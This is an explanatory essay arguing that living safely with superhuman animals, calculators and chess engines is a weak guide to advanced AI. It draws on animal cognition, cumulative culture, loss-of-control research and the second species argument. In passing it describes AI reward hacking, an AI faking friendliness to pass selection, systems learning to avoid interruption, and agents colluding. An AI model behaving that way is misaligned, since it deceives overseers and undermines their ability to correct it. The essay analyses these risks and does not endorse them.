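# Why living with superhuman animals and tools is a poor guide to advanced AI

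## The comparison and the inference drawn from it

Many animals and machines outperform people at particular tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three examples in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*: bats read sonar signals better than people do, calculators are better at arithmetic, and chess programs beat them at chess. People live with all of these without much trouble. Some technologists and writers infer that people will be able to live just as safely with artificial intelligence (AI) once it outperforms them at a great many things. This inference is called the coexistence argument below.

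Bostrom did not draw that inference. In the passage, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, he goes on to predict that software will overtake people at more and more specific tasks. He then adds that certain "profound issues" arise only with machines general enough to replace humans across the board. He contrasts these machines, which were his concern, with bats and calculators. Those are examples of narrow systems, meaning animal abilities or machines that excel only within a small, fixed range of tasks.

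The technology writer Kevin Kelly used the same kind of example for the opposite purpose in the 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on Kelly's website, The Technium. A squirrel can remember for years where several thousand acorns are, which no person could do. A calculator is a "genius in math". Google's memory exceeds anyone's, yet nobody calls Google superhuman, because people do so many other things better. Kelly finds the same pattern in the history of engines. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Kelly expects AI to develop in the same way, into hundreds of specialised kinds of mind, and argues that even human minds are not general-purpose.

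That claim is about what AI will be like. Kelly addresses control in an earlier essay, The Technium's *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, arguing that if AI systems make decisions people regret, people will change the algorithms. Kelly ends the 2017 essay by granting that it could be wrong, and treats superhuman AI like an asteroid strike, as a danger that deserves some preparation but should not govern policy.

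Others compare AI to vehicles and colleagues. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told The Guardian that a car goes faster than a human runner, yet nobody concludes that the car has become a better runner (excerpted in Nielsen 2023, *Jaron Lanier Interview With The Guardian*). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AI does not intimidate him because he already works among "superhuman people" who do their jobs far better than he could (Fortune 2025). Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, went further. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he expects AI to surpass people in every domain but humans to stay on top, because he believes the urge to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence. He told an audience at an Nvidia conference that people will be the "boss" of a superintelligent staff (published in Entrepreneur).

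Written out as premises, the argument common to these remarks looks like this:

1. Some animals, machines and people outperform the rest of us at particular tasks.
2. People live safely with them.
3. Advanced AI will resemble them in outperforming people, though at many more tasks.
4. Therefore, people can live safely with advanced AI.

No one quoted above states the inference this baldly, and a careful defender would want to add something to it. It also differs from the view of AI as a normal technology, which rests on how slowly societies adopt inventions and doesn't depend on comparisons with animals. But the bare version makes the comparison persuasive in conversation, so we should ask what kind of argument it is.

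### How arguments from analogy succeed or fail

An argument from analogy uses a familiar case, the source, to reach a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form: the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or a similar one. In the coexistence argument, the source is familiar animals, tools and colleagues, the known resemblance is superior performance, and the further feature is that people are safe.

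Absurd arguments can take this form as easily as good ones, and counting resemblances does not distinguish them. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as the relation "is congruent with" among line segments. For instance, each holds between a thing and itself, and if it holds between A and B, it also holds between B and A. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be silly to expect congruent line segments to do so, because the shared logical rules have nothing to do with why swans gather.

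The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes two conditions instead of counting resemblances. The source must show a clear connection between the known resemblance and the further feature, and no critical difference may stop that connection from holding in the target. Courts routinely reason this way. In 1932 the House of Lords found a manufacturer of ginger beer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle, partly because the customer had no chance to examine the contents. Judges later applied the same principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. They refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he could examine the crane and knew of its defects. A crane and a lift have much in common, but the decision depended on whether the new case had the feature that produced liability in the old one.

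By this standard, the four lines above leave out a necessary premise. The only resemblance they cite is superior performance, which is not what makes a calculator safe. The missing premise is roughly that people are safe with these animals and machines because of some feature F, and that advanced AI will have F too. The strength of the argument therefore depends on what F is.

Some answers would use the same comparison to argue the opposite. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith describes a bite from a pet rabbit and remarks that a tiger in its place would have been fatal. Smith argues that people keep pets smaller and weaker than themselves so that they can train them and restrain them if necessary. Until now, people have also been the most intelligent things on the planet. If human intelligence has kept stronger animals in check,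 then an AI that exceeds it removes the cause of that safety, and the long peaceful record with animals is no reason to expect the same with AI.

Smith's tiger comparison has to pass the same test, though, and LeCun's objection applies to it. A tiger hunts because evolution made it a predator, but LeCun argues that nobody is designing AI to compete with humans for the same resources or to put its own survival first. Alarming comparisons can rest on loose resemblance as easily as soothing ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) makes a similar point about the common comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. It argues that both may threaten whole societies, but that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy.

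A defender of the coexistence argument might reply that people often reason well from analogy without knowing the causes. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, from the colour of the light to the smell of sulphur, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and the one he predicted, yet the encyclopedia treats his argument as plausible. The defender could add that people's record of living with animals and tools is longer than Franklin's list. The reply has some force. But lightning and the electrical fluid matched in every respect that anyone could then compare, whereas advanced AI already differs from a calculator in obvious ways. Franklin also called for an experiment to test his prediction, and a failed lightning rod experiment would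 not have endangered humanity, as a failure with advanced AI could.

Bats and calculators do refute the belief, if anyone holds it, that whatever surpasses people at a task is dangerous for that reason alone. Drawing reassurance about AI from this also requires F.

Four properties are the leading candidates for explaining the difference, because the familiar animals and machines lack them or have them only in part. Generality is the range of tasks and environments in which a system can succeed, including ones nobody built it for. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is best explained by its favouring some outcomes over others. Agency, which comes in degrees, is making and carrying out plans toward an objective without step-by-step direction. Strategic awareness is using a model of the world good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people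 and resources.

The defenders rely on different properties from among these. Kelly is confident largely because he thinks AI's generality is limited. LeCun concedes that point entirely and relies on goals. One sceptic quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) relies on agency, complaining that the dystopian picture of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". The survey answers that separating the two does not make either one free of risk. Evidence that AI has become more general would therefore weaken Kelly's argument but not LeCun's.

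### The AI systems in question

Much of today's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, is built around a language model. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. To produce an answer, the program picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Predicting the next line of a proof or a working computer program is hard, and a system that does it well has had to learn a good deal about proofs and programs.

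Language models acquire these abilities through training, rather than from engineers writing them in by hand. A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, developers feed the network very large amounts of data, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Over many adjustments the network comes to represent patterns that no one specified. This complicates Kelly's remedy of changing the algorithms. When a language model behaves badly, its developers typically train it further and then test whether the behaviour has gone, whereas an engineer can look for the faulty step in the design of a calculator that gives wrong sums. The report notes that the inner workings of language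 models remain poorly understood.

After learning to predict text, a model usually goes through further training, some of it by reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model attempts a task, such as a programming exercise, many times. A person, another model or a simple automatic check scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward is a number used to make this adjustment, not something the model receives as a dog receives a biscuit. The score determines which results are rewarded, but not how the model reaches them. If an attempt earns a high score by exploiting a gap in the check, training reinforces that method just as it would an honest one.

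A language model on its own only produces text. To make an AI agent, developers connect the model to software that lets it take many actions in sequence, such as running code or browsing the web. For example, when a user asks an agent to fix a faulty program, the software sends the model the request and a list of available commands. The model outputs a command to run the program's tests, and the software runs them and adds the resulting error message to the model's input. The model then outputs a change to the code and another test command, and this continues until the tests pass or the software reaches some limit. Smith describes an agent as a program that keeps applying AI "over and over until a task is complete", which is about right. The user sets the task and may never see the steps in between. Chess engines also choose their own moves, but only on a chessboard.

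### Injury and loss of control

In the second premise of the coexistence argument, "safely" can mean safe from injury or safe from losing control of the future, so that people go on deciding what happens to them. The familiar cases are not especially reassuring about injury, since tigers and cars kill people and even a rabbit can draw blood. The record on control is excellent, however, and no tiger, for example, has ever decided where humans may live.

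Humans hold that kind of power over other animals. A chimpanzee can injure a person badly, but according to an online forum post, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, humans control the future of life on Earth, including chimpanzee life, in a way that chimpanzees do not. Chimpanzees would be in much the same position even if no human ever attacked one, because humans would still decide what happens to the forest.

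Researchers have tried to define the second kind of danger precisely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, describe a classification by Stix and colleagues based on severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the consequences. An event low on both is a deviation. An event with high severity but low persistence is a bounded loss of control, such as when an automated system blacks out a region and engineers restore power by evening. A strict loss of control is high on both.

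People can also lose control of AI without being attacked. Uuk and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, from passive loss. In passive loss, people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or feel pressure from competitors, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise. LeCun's comparison to a boss with a brilliant staff addresses active loss, if the staff really have no wish to dominate. It is much less reassuring about passive loss, because a boss who cannot follow the staff's reasoning may end up approving whatever they propose. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that people could cause a loss of control deliberately, by choosing to release highly agentic systems.

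People still disagree about how likely any of this is. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of properties that could contribute to active loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation, and rated the case "weakly plausible". That rating describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Many of the experiments used artificial settings, and the systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, which is old for this field.

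The two kinds of safety also call for different remedies. People made cars safer by studying crashes, and Kelly's plan for AI is similar, in that people would wait for a decision they regret and then correct it. This is sensible for injuries and for any failure that leaves the same people in charge. It cannot be the plan for a strict loss of control, because people would no longer be able to make the correction.

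## Why animals with superior abilities do not endanger human control

Many animals have abilities that no person can match. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) mentions the exceptional memory of birds that hide food and the navigation of homing pigeons. Each of these skills evolved to solve a fairly specific problem in the animal's life and is of little use for anything else. A better test of the coexistence argument would be an animal that beats people at something closer to human thought, and there is a well-known candidate.

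In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa studied Ayumu, a chimpanzee at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, and five other chimpanzees. All six had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in ascending order on a screen. In the hardest test, five numerals appeared briefly at scattered positions before white squares covered them, and the subject had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Random guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts. The shortest exposure was 210 milliseconds, too brief for the eyes to explore the screen. Nine university students and Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse as the exposure shortened. Ayumu did about as well at 210 milliseconds as at 650, and outperformed every student.

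Ayumu also had many practice sessions before the measured ones, while the students had none, as Silberberg and Kearns (2009) pointed out in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*. They gave two people practice, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy of about 79%. Two people is a very small sample, and Matsuzawa has since reported 80% accuracy in chimpanzees with eight numerals, so the question of which species is better at the task may still be open. But even if Ayumu does have the better memory for numerals, people are no less safe, because he can do almost nothing with it away from the screen.

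### Apes compared with small children

Herrmann and colleagues tested two explanations for the human advantage over apes. They reasoned that if humans simply have more general intelligence, even small children should outperform apes on every kind of task. Children too young for school should lead only on social tasks if the advantage lies in learning from other people.

The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward as its hiding place moved or reaching for food with a stick. Others were social, such as following a person's gaze or solving a problem after watching someone else solve it. On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees each got about 68% of trials right and orangutans about 59%. The chimpanzees beat the children at adding quantities and using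 the stick. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74%, and both ape species scored between 33% and 36%.

The social gap may be partly due to the set-up. All the experimenters were human, which plausibly helped the children read their gestures, although the apes had grown up in close contact with human carers. It is harder to explain why children of this age did no better than chimpanzees on the physical tests, even though human brains are roughly three times as large as those of other great apes. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer later gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that the monkeys performed largely like apes (*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, 2012).

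Human adults are far better than any ape at physics and engineering. But at age two they did only about as well as chimpanzees on tasks with sticks and cups, and they acquired most of their later advantage from other people.

### Planning in a chimpanzee and in ravens

An inability to plan also does not fully explain why animals are safe to live with, because at least one chimpanzee appears to have planned ahead. In 1997 Santino, a male at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden, began to pull stones out of the moat around the chimpanzees' island and pile them on the shore facing the visitors. Hours later, he threw them at the crowd. The cognitive scientist Mathias Osvath reported a decade of this behaviour in 2009. According to Scientific American's *Planning of the Apes*, Santino collected the stones before the zoo opened at 10 in the morning, in time for a dominance display at about 11, and also chipped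 discs out of the island's concrete to throw. Santino was calm while collecting the stones and agitated while throwing them, which was part of Osvath's evidence for foresight.

Critics objected that nobody had recorded in detail how the first piles came about, so the habit could have begun by accident. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* (Osvath and Karvonen, 2012) does not supply that record, but it describes what was probably the start of a new habit. Early in the 2010 season, a guide moved visitors back whenever Santino made an aggressive display. On the second day, after a group had left, Santino carried a heap of hay from the indoor enclosure, set it down near the visitors' area and put projectiles under it. When the group returned an hour later, he was sitting beside the hay and threw one without any warning display. Over the season the researchers recovered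 46 projectiles, 35 of them from hiding places. Santino displayed before seven of eight throws or attempted throws with visible projectiles, and before none of the eight with hidden ones. All of this comes from a single animal, and the researchers allow that he could have done it by understanding lines of sight, without any notion of what visitors think.

Experiments with ravens are better controlled. Kabadayi and Osvath, in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, taught five captive ravens that a certain stone would open a box of food, or that a person would exchange a certain token for food. Ravens don't habitually use tools in the wild, and nobody has seen them barter there, so neither task drew on their habit of hiding food. The birds then had to pick the useful object from a tray of useless ones when neither the box nor the trader was there. With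 a 15-minute delay, they chose the stone and later used it in about 79% of trials. With a 17-hour delay, they succeeded in about 89% of trials with the stone and 96% with the token. When the tray also held food they could eat at once, they chose the stone or token instead about 73% of the time.

This looks like planning, but a simpler process might produce it. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the raven experiments and a similar study of apes using a model that learns only by association. Whenever the simulated animal acts, the model adjusts v, its estimate of how valuable that action is in that situation, by the rule

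Δv = α(u + w − v).

Here u is the inborn value of whatever comes next, which is high for food; w is the value it has acquired through experience; and α sets the speed of learning. A second rule raises w for anything that regularly comes before something valuable. A box that has yielded food therefore becomes attractive in its own right, and so does picking up the stone that opens it, even when the food is several steps away. The simulated animals reproduced key patterns in the published results. Kabadayi and Osvath counter that their ravens chose the useful object every time when they could use it right away but less often when they had to wait, as if they took the delay into account. But Lind simulated that experiment too and concluded that learning by association might fully account for the results.

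Lind also notes that related learning methods produced programs that beat human masters at chess and Go, so we should be careful about taking comfort in an animal or a machine "only" associating. A better explanation of our safety is that these animals can bring about very little. The ravens used two objects, in ways people had trained them to, over less than a day. Santino's scheme covered the next group of visitors and a few metres of shoreline, while a keeper watched from a hiding place, guides warned the visitors, and researchers cleared away the leftover missiles every evening.

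The zoo also castrated Santino in the hope of reducing his aggression. In December 2022, when several chimpanzees got out of their enclosure, staff shot four of them dead, including Santino. He could prepare for what visitors would do an hour later, so he evidently had some capacity to prepare for the future. But nothing in his recorded behaviour suggests that he could represent what the zoo might do to him, why, or how to prevent it, so he seems to have lacked strategic awareness.

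### Cumulative culture

A zookeeper alone on the island with Santino, and without equipment, would have been in danger. The zoo's advantage came from fences, veterinary medicine, radios and firearms, none of which its staff had invented. Such things come from a process researchers call cumulative culture, in which someone improves a technique, others learn it, and one of them improves it further. After enough repetitions, the result is something no individual could have invented alone. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, give the example of splitting the atom, which nobody starting from scratch could achieve in one lifetime, or even think of attempting.

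The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in the 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* that our species dominates mainly because of cumulative culture rather than individual intelligence. On Henrich's account, people are unusually good at working out whom to copy, and they often copy procedures without knowing why they work. Large, well-connected groups produce more improvements and lose fewer of them. Over many generations, the group comes to know far more than any member could discover alone.

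Henrich's evidence includes European explorers who got lost in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior. Like the local Yandruwandha people, they ate nardoo, a fern whose spore cases make a kind of flour, but they seem not to have copied the preparation that makes it safe. Both men died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were not stupid and had every reason to think hard, but the knowledge they needed had taken generations to build up. Drawing on Henrich, Carlsmith (2021) remarks in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

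Other animals have some of the ingredients. *Chimpanzee culture beyond the conspicuous* presents evidence that wild chimpanzees learn a broad range of everyday skills by watching one another, and reports that an adult often eats several hundred kinds of food. It is harder to establish whether an animal can learn from others something it could not have worked out alone. In March 2024, two teams published experiments that count against the once-common opinion that only humans can.

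In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues gave a puzzle box to each of two groups of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, drop the ball into it, and push the drawer shut. None of the 66 chimpanzees did this in three months, though each group once broke the lid off and took the peanuts. The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch. Fourteen of them learned the skill, each after watching it done successfully at least nine times. Many others watched and never learned it, including one who had 406 chances to see it done.

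Bridges and colleagues ran a similar experiment with bumblebees. They built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push a red tab and reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to the boxes for 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. Even the bees trained as demonstrators learned the first step only because the experimenters temporarily put sugar there too. But when untrained bees foraged alongside a demonstrator, 5 out of 15 learned the whole sequence without getting a reward for the first step.

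So this kind of copying does not seem to need a large brain. But the experiments don't show that bees could develop advanced technology, because in both of them people invented the solution and trained the first animal to perform it, and the other animals copied that one skill. Bridges and colleagues describe longer sequences outside the laboratory. Japanese macaques began by wiping sand off sweet potatoes in a stream, and within a decade they were dipping them in seawater between bites, perhaps for the taste. By the 1980s, some were digging secluded pools where they could wash potatoes without attracting thieves. The tradition has grown more elaborate, but it has not extended beyond preparing potatoes.

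Cumulative culture also explains why the many talents of different animals do not combine into a threat. Each narrow ability stays with the species that evolved it, so bats cannot teach tigers to use sonar, and chimpanzees do not enlist the help of ravens. People can make use of these abilities, and have built sonar, kept homing pigeons and bred dogs for their sense of smell.

### Who bears the cost of coexistence

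Animals do harm people. The World Health Organization estimates that snakebites kill between 81,000 and 138,000 people a year and leave about three times as many with amputations or other permanent disabilities. Snakes do this without planning to, as do pathogens, which harm far more people. These deaths have not given snakes any control over human affairs, so the second premise of the coexistence argument still holds for control, though it was never quite true for injury.

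Humans do far more harm to animals than animals do to humans. In 2023 Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated that the world's wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes in total and its wild marine mammals about 40 million. Humans weigh about 390 million tonnes and their livestock about 630 million, which is roughly twenty and thirty times the weight of all wild land mammals.

Hunting shows the same imbalance. In *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators* (2015), Chris Darimont and colleagues found that human hunters and fishers kill adult prey at up to 14 times the median rate of other predators. The rates were especially high for fish and for land carnivores, which include some of the animals best able to kill a person.

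The research on animal minds depends on this imbalance, too. Every ape and raven in the experiments described above lived in a sanctuary, a zoo or a research facility. Some had good care and a fair amount of freedom, but people decided where they lived and what problems they faced.

The record of coexistence with animals shows that the species in control has been able to live with the others on terms that suit it. Anyone who expects to live with advanced AI in the same way is assuming that people will still be in control, which the argument was supposed to give us a reason to believe.

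### The gorilla problem and the second species argument

Several writers on AI risk describe human control from the animals' point of view. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects their accounts in *Second species argument for AI x-risk*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "the gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet they depend on human decisions as much as chimpanzees do.

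AI Impacts also sets out the argument that humans dominate other species primarily because of their superior cognitive abilities, and will therefore lose control over the future if another "species" with still better abilities appears. The last premise is that AI will become that species. Bostrom asks why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals never switched humanity off, since they certainly had reasons to. He answers that people anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would do this much better.

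The researcher Richard Ngo puts the argument more carefully. If AI systems eventually surpass people at the tasks "by which we maintain and exert that control", and also don't want to obey, Ngo argues that humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. Someone who accepts LeCun's view that intelligence brings no urge to dominate can agree that AI systems will surpass people at these tasks and still reject the conclusion.

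Both versions are arguments from analogy and have to meet the same standard as the coexistence argument. Carlsmith, who takes the risk from AI seriously, calls the appeal to chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". For one thing, chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. AI Impacts makes a similar point about elephants and moths. There is no hierarchy in which each species rules the one below it, though there should be one if greater intelligence were enough for dominance.

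These examples refute the claim that the more intelligent species always controls the less intelligent one. They are much weaker evidence against Ngo's version, which concerns only the tasks that give people their control. Carlsmith's list of powerful tasks includes scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and political and military strategy. Chimpanzees have no lead over mice in science or engineering, because neither species does any. An advantage in intelligence may therefore bring no power until it extends to tasks like these. That gives some reassurance about an AI system that is brilliant at one thing, but very little about one that is better than people at every task on the list.

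If culture put humans in charge, as Henrich argues, then the first premise of the second species argument is wrong, or at least badly incomplete. A newcomer that could out-think any individual person might be no better off than Burke and Wills. It would face the accumulated knowledge and institutions of eight billion people, and we have no animal precedent from which to predict the outcome.

But language models, unlike the explorers, start with much of the culture that took people thousands of years to build, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Carlsmith notes that non-human agents could form groups and use technology as people do, and that artificial systems are much easier to duplicate than brains and can pass information to each other more easily. In the Zambian sanctuary, a skill spread from two trained chimpanzees to fourteen others over 39 two-hour sessions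 in each group, and most of the animals never learned it. By contrast, a developer can reproduce all of a trained model's skills on another computer by copying its weights.

This reply has limits, because writing leaves out a lot of practical skill, like how to swim. AI also depends on parts of human culture that people run, such as power stations, courts and supply chains. So AI would probably need time and a good deal of human cooperation to gain the kind of power that culture has given people, but that does not mean it never could. If anything, the emphasis on culture is a reason to worry less about a single superhuman mind and more about large numbers of systems that learn from people and from one another.

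Carlsmith considers a different objection more important. People will control many parts of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans. People can inspect AI systems, retrain those that cause trouble or decide not to build any, and gorillas had no such options with early humans. This difference is critical by Bartha's standard, and it is probably the best reason to doubt that people will end up in the gorillas' position.

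How much people's control over the process helps depends on how well they can steer it. Carlsmith adds that this control may not be enough to get the outcomes they want, and finds the comparison with evolution "somewhat sobering". Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more descendants, yet it produced people who pursue other goals and use contraception. Developers are far more deliberate than natural selection, but they too reward results without choosing what goes on inside the system.

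The second species argument therefore falls well short of proving that AI will take control. Carlsmith bases his own case instead on a longer argument about AI systems that plan and seek power. In 2021 he put the chance of such systems permanently disempowering humanity by 2070 at about 5%, and the following year he raised it to more than 10%.

### Domestication and mutualism

If steering makes the difference, dogs may be a better comparison than gorillas. Dogs descend from wolves, and they now guard children. Selective breeding can also work quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment with silver foxes from fur farms, breeding only the tamest. By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for human attention and licked the experimenters. AI developers also select, since they reinforce the behaviour they want and can withhold a model that fails its tests. On this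 view, advanced AI will be something like a dog with unusual talents.

Belyaev's foxes had no idea what he was doing, which weakens an otherwise attractive model. A fox could not work out that friendly foxes were chosen to breed, then fake friendliness until it was chosen. An AI system might be able to if it had enough situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. Breeders could also recover from mistakes, because a fox that turned out badly might bite a handler, but the handler would still decide which foxes bred next. As Smith's remarks about pets imply, people domesticated animals that they could restrain if the breeding failed.

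AI systems could also end up domesticating people. Livestock are very successful by weight, as Greenspoon's figures show. Cattle have food, veterinary care and protection from wolves, but people decide when they breed and when they die. A dog's life is much nicer, but a dog has no say in whether its owner moves house or has it neutered. If AI systems looked after people in this way, people might be safe from injury and even content, but they would have lost control, perhaps without any system having opposed them.

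Ecologists describe a more equal arrangement, called mutualism, in which two species benefit each other. The greater honeyguide, an African bird, leads people to wild bees' nests. The people break open the nests and take the honey, and the bird eats the wax. Neither species bred the other or commands it. People and AI could have a similar partnership, with AI supplying labour and expertise while people supply electricity, computer chips and repairs.

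This works for the honeyguide partly because the bird and the people want different things from the nest. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes the opposite case, saying that two species will come into conflict if they want the same thing and only one can have it. His preferred solution is for humans and AI to merge in some way. A defender of mutualism can reply with LeCun's point that nobody needs to build AI that competes with people for the same resources.

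Even without such a conflict, a partnership like this lasts only while each side has something the other cannot get more cheaply elsewhere. American horses and mules long received food and shelter in return for their work. There were about 26 million of them around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960. Tractors and trucks did the same work for less, so farmers, without having turned against the animals, stopped breeding those they no longer needed. AI systems today need people to build and run the machines they depend on, which gives people a strong position as long as other machines cannot do that work.

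## Why calculators and chess engines stay under control

Tractors outperform both people and horses, yet farmers still control their farms. Machines seem to be the best case for the coexistence argument because people design them and can switch them off. Bostrom's two examples, the calculator and the chess program, test the argument better than a tractor does, because arithmetic and chess once seemed to require a mind. The two machines are safe for different reasons.

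### The calculator

When someone types 7 × 8, a calculator stores the digits, carries out a fixed procedure on them, displays 56 and stops until the next key press. It computes a function from the keys pressed to the number displayed. It never compares 56 with other numbers it could display to pick the one with the best consequences. The user decides whether to use the answer to order carpet or aim a mortar. A faster calculator with a longer display would still only compute a function.

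Calculating machines sometimes go wrong. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. A table the chip used for division was missing five entries, and Intel eventually offered to replace the affected chips. A faulty Pentium made the same mistake every time it did the same division, so the fault was easy to confirm.

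A calculator lacks generality, goals, agency and strategic awareness, so we can't learn from its good record which of the four matters. A chess engine is more informative because it plans and has something like a goal.

### Inside a chess engine

A chess engine compares alternatives. Write s for the state of the game, L(s) for the set of legal moves in that state, and V(s, a) for the engine's estimate of how well the game will go after move a. The engine plays

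a* = argmax V(s, a), where a must belong to L(s),

which means the legal move with the highest estimate.

Nearly all the work goes into computing V. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, then the champion engine, did this. Stockfish scored a position by adding up features that people had chosen, such as pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a weight. It looked ahead, assuming that each side would choose its best move, and carried the scores from the end of each line of play back to the current position. It searched about 70 million positions a second.

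Silver and colleagues worked at DeepMind, Google's AI company, and their own program, AlphaZero, learned its estimates by playing against itself. It began with random moves and played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. The result of each game, z, was −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win. Training adjusted a neural network so that its prediction of the result, v, came closer to z, by reducing (z − v)². In a 100-game match AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28 times, drew the other 72 games and lost none, while searching only 80,000 positions a second. (Strictly, AlphaZero plays the move that its search has explored most. But the search favours moves with high estimates, so the formula above is close enough.)

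The network has only a few inputs. It receives the positions of the pieces now and at the seven previous steps, and whether each position has occurred before. It also receives the colour of the player to move, the number of moves so far, which castling moves remain legal, and how long the game has gone without progress, because chess has a rule that ends such games in a draw. The output covers 4,672 conceivable moves, each defined by a piece's starting square and the way it moves. The program then sets the probability of every illegal move to zero.

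These states and actions don't include the operator, the power switch or the computer that runs the program. Suppose an operator reaches for the plug just as AlphaZero is about to win. The network's input is the same as it would be if the operator were absent, so AlphaZero plays the same move, and no chess move could keep the computer plugged in. More training or a bigger computer would improve the estimates in V, but L(s) would still contain only chess moves. The closest thing a tournament engine has to information about its own circumstances is the time left on its clock, which it uses to decide how long to search.

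### Planners inside a game

Researchers who worry about AI mostly disagree with the claim that AlphaZero is safe because it has no goals and merely calculates. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) counts a chess-playing AI as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. Carlsmith counts AlphaZero as a planner, unlike a thermostat or a ball rolling downhill, because it uses a model of the world to pursue an objective. That model is the rules of chess, which AlphaZero uses to work out where a sequence of moves would lead.

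AlphaZero's safety probably doesn't depend on people having given it that model, because DeepMind's next program, MuZero, learned its own without being given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the three learned functions it uses. The first turns the board or the screen into a set of numbers. The second takes those numbers and an imagined move, and predicts the next set of numbers and any points scored. The third predicts, from each set, which move to play and how the game will end. MuZero plans by chaining these predictions together. It matched AlphaZero at chess and the Japanese game shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record on a standard collection of 57 Atari video games.

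MuZero works out the rules of its games for itself, and nothing in its design requires its internal numbers to represent pieces on a board. But training only improved its predictions of moves, points and results. Knowledge of the operator would not have helped with these, because the operator never affected how a training game went. MuZero's safety therefore comes from what it trained on. If someone had regularly interrupted its games in a way it could predict and avoid, and it had lost points as a result, the same algorithm could have learned to avoid the interruptions.

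Planning toward a goal does not by itself make a machine dangerous. In AlphaZero and MuZero, the goal, the model and the available actions all stay inside the game, so these systems plan without strategic awareness. Their skill doesn't carry over to other games either, and according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), an AlphaZero network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Bengio and colleagues accept that people might operate narrow agents safely if limits on the agents' abilities make the risk of losing control small enough, but they warn that several such agents could collude.

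### Language models told to win at chess

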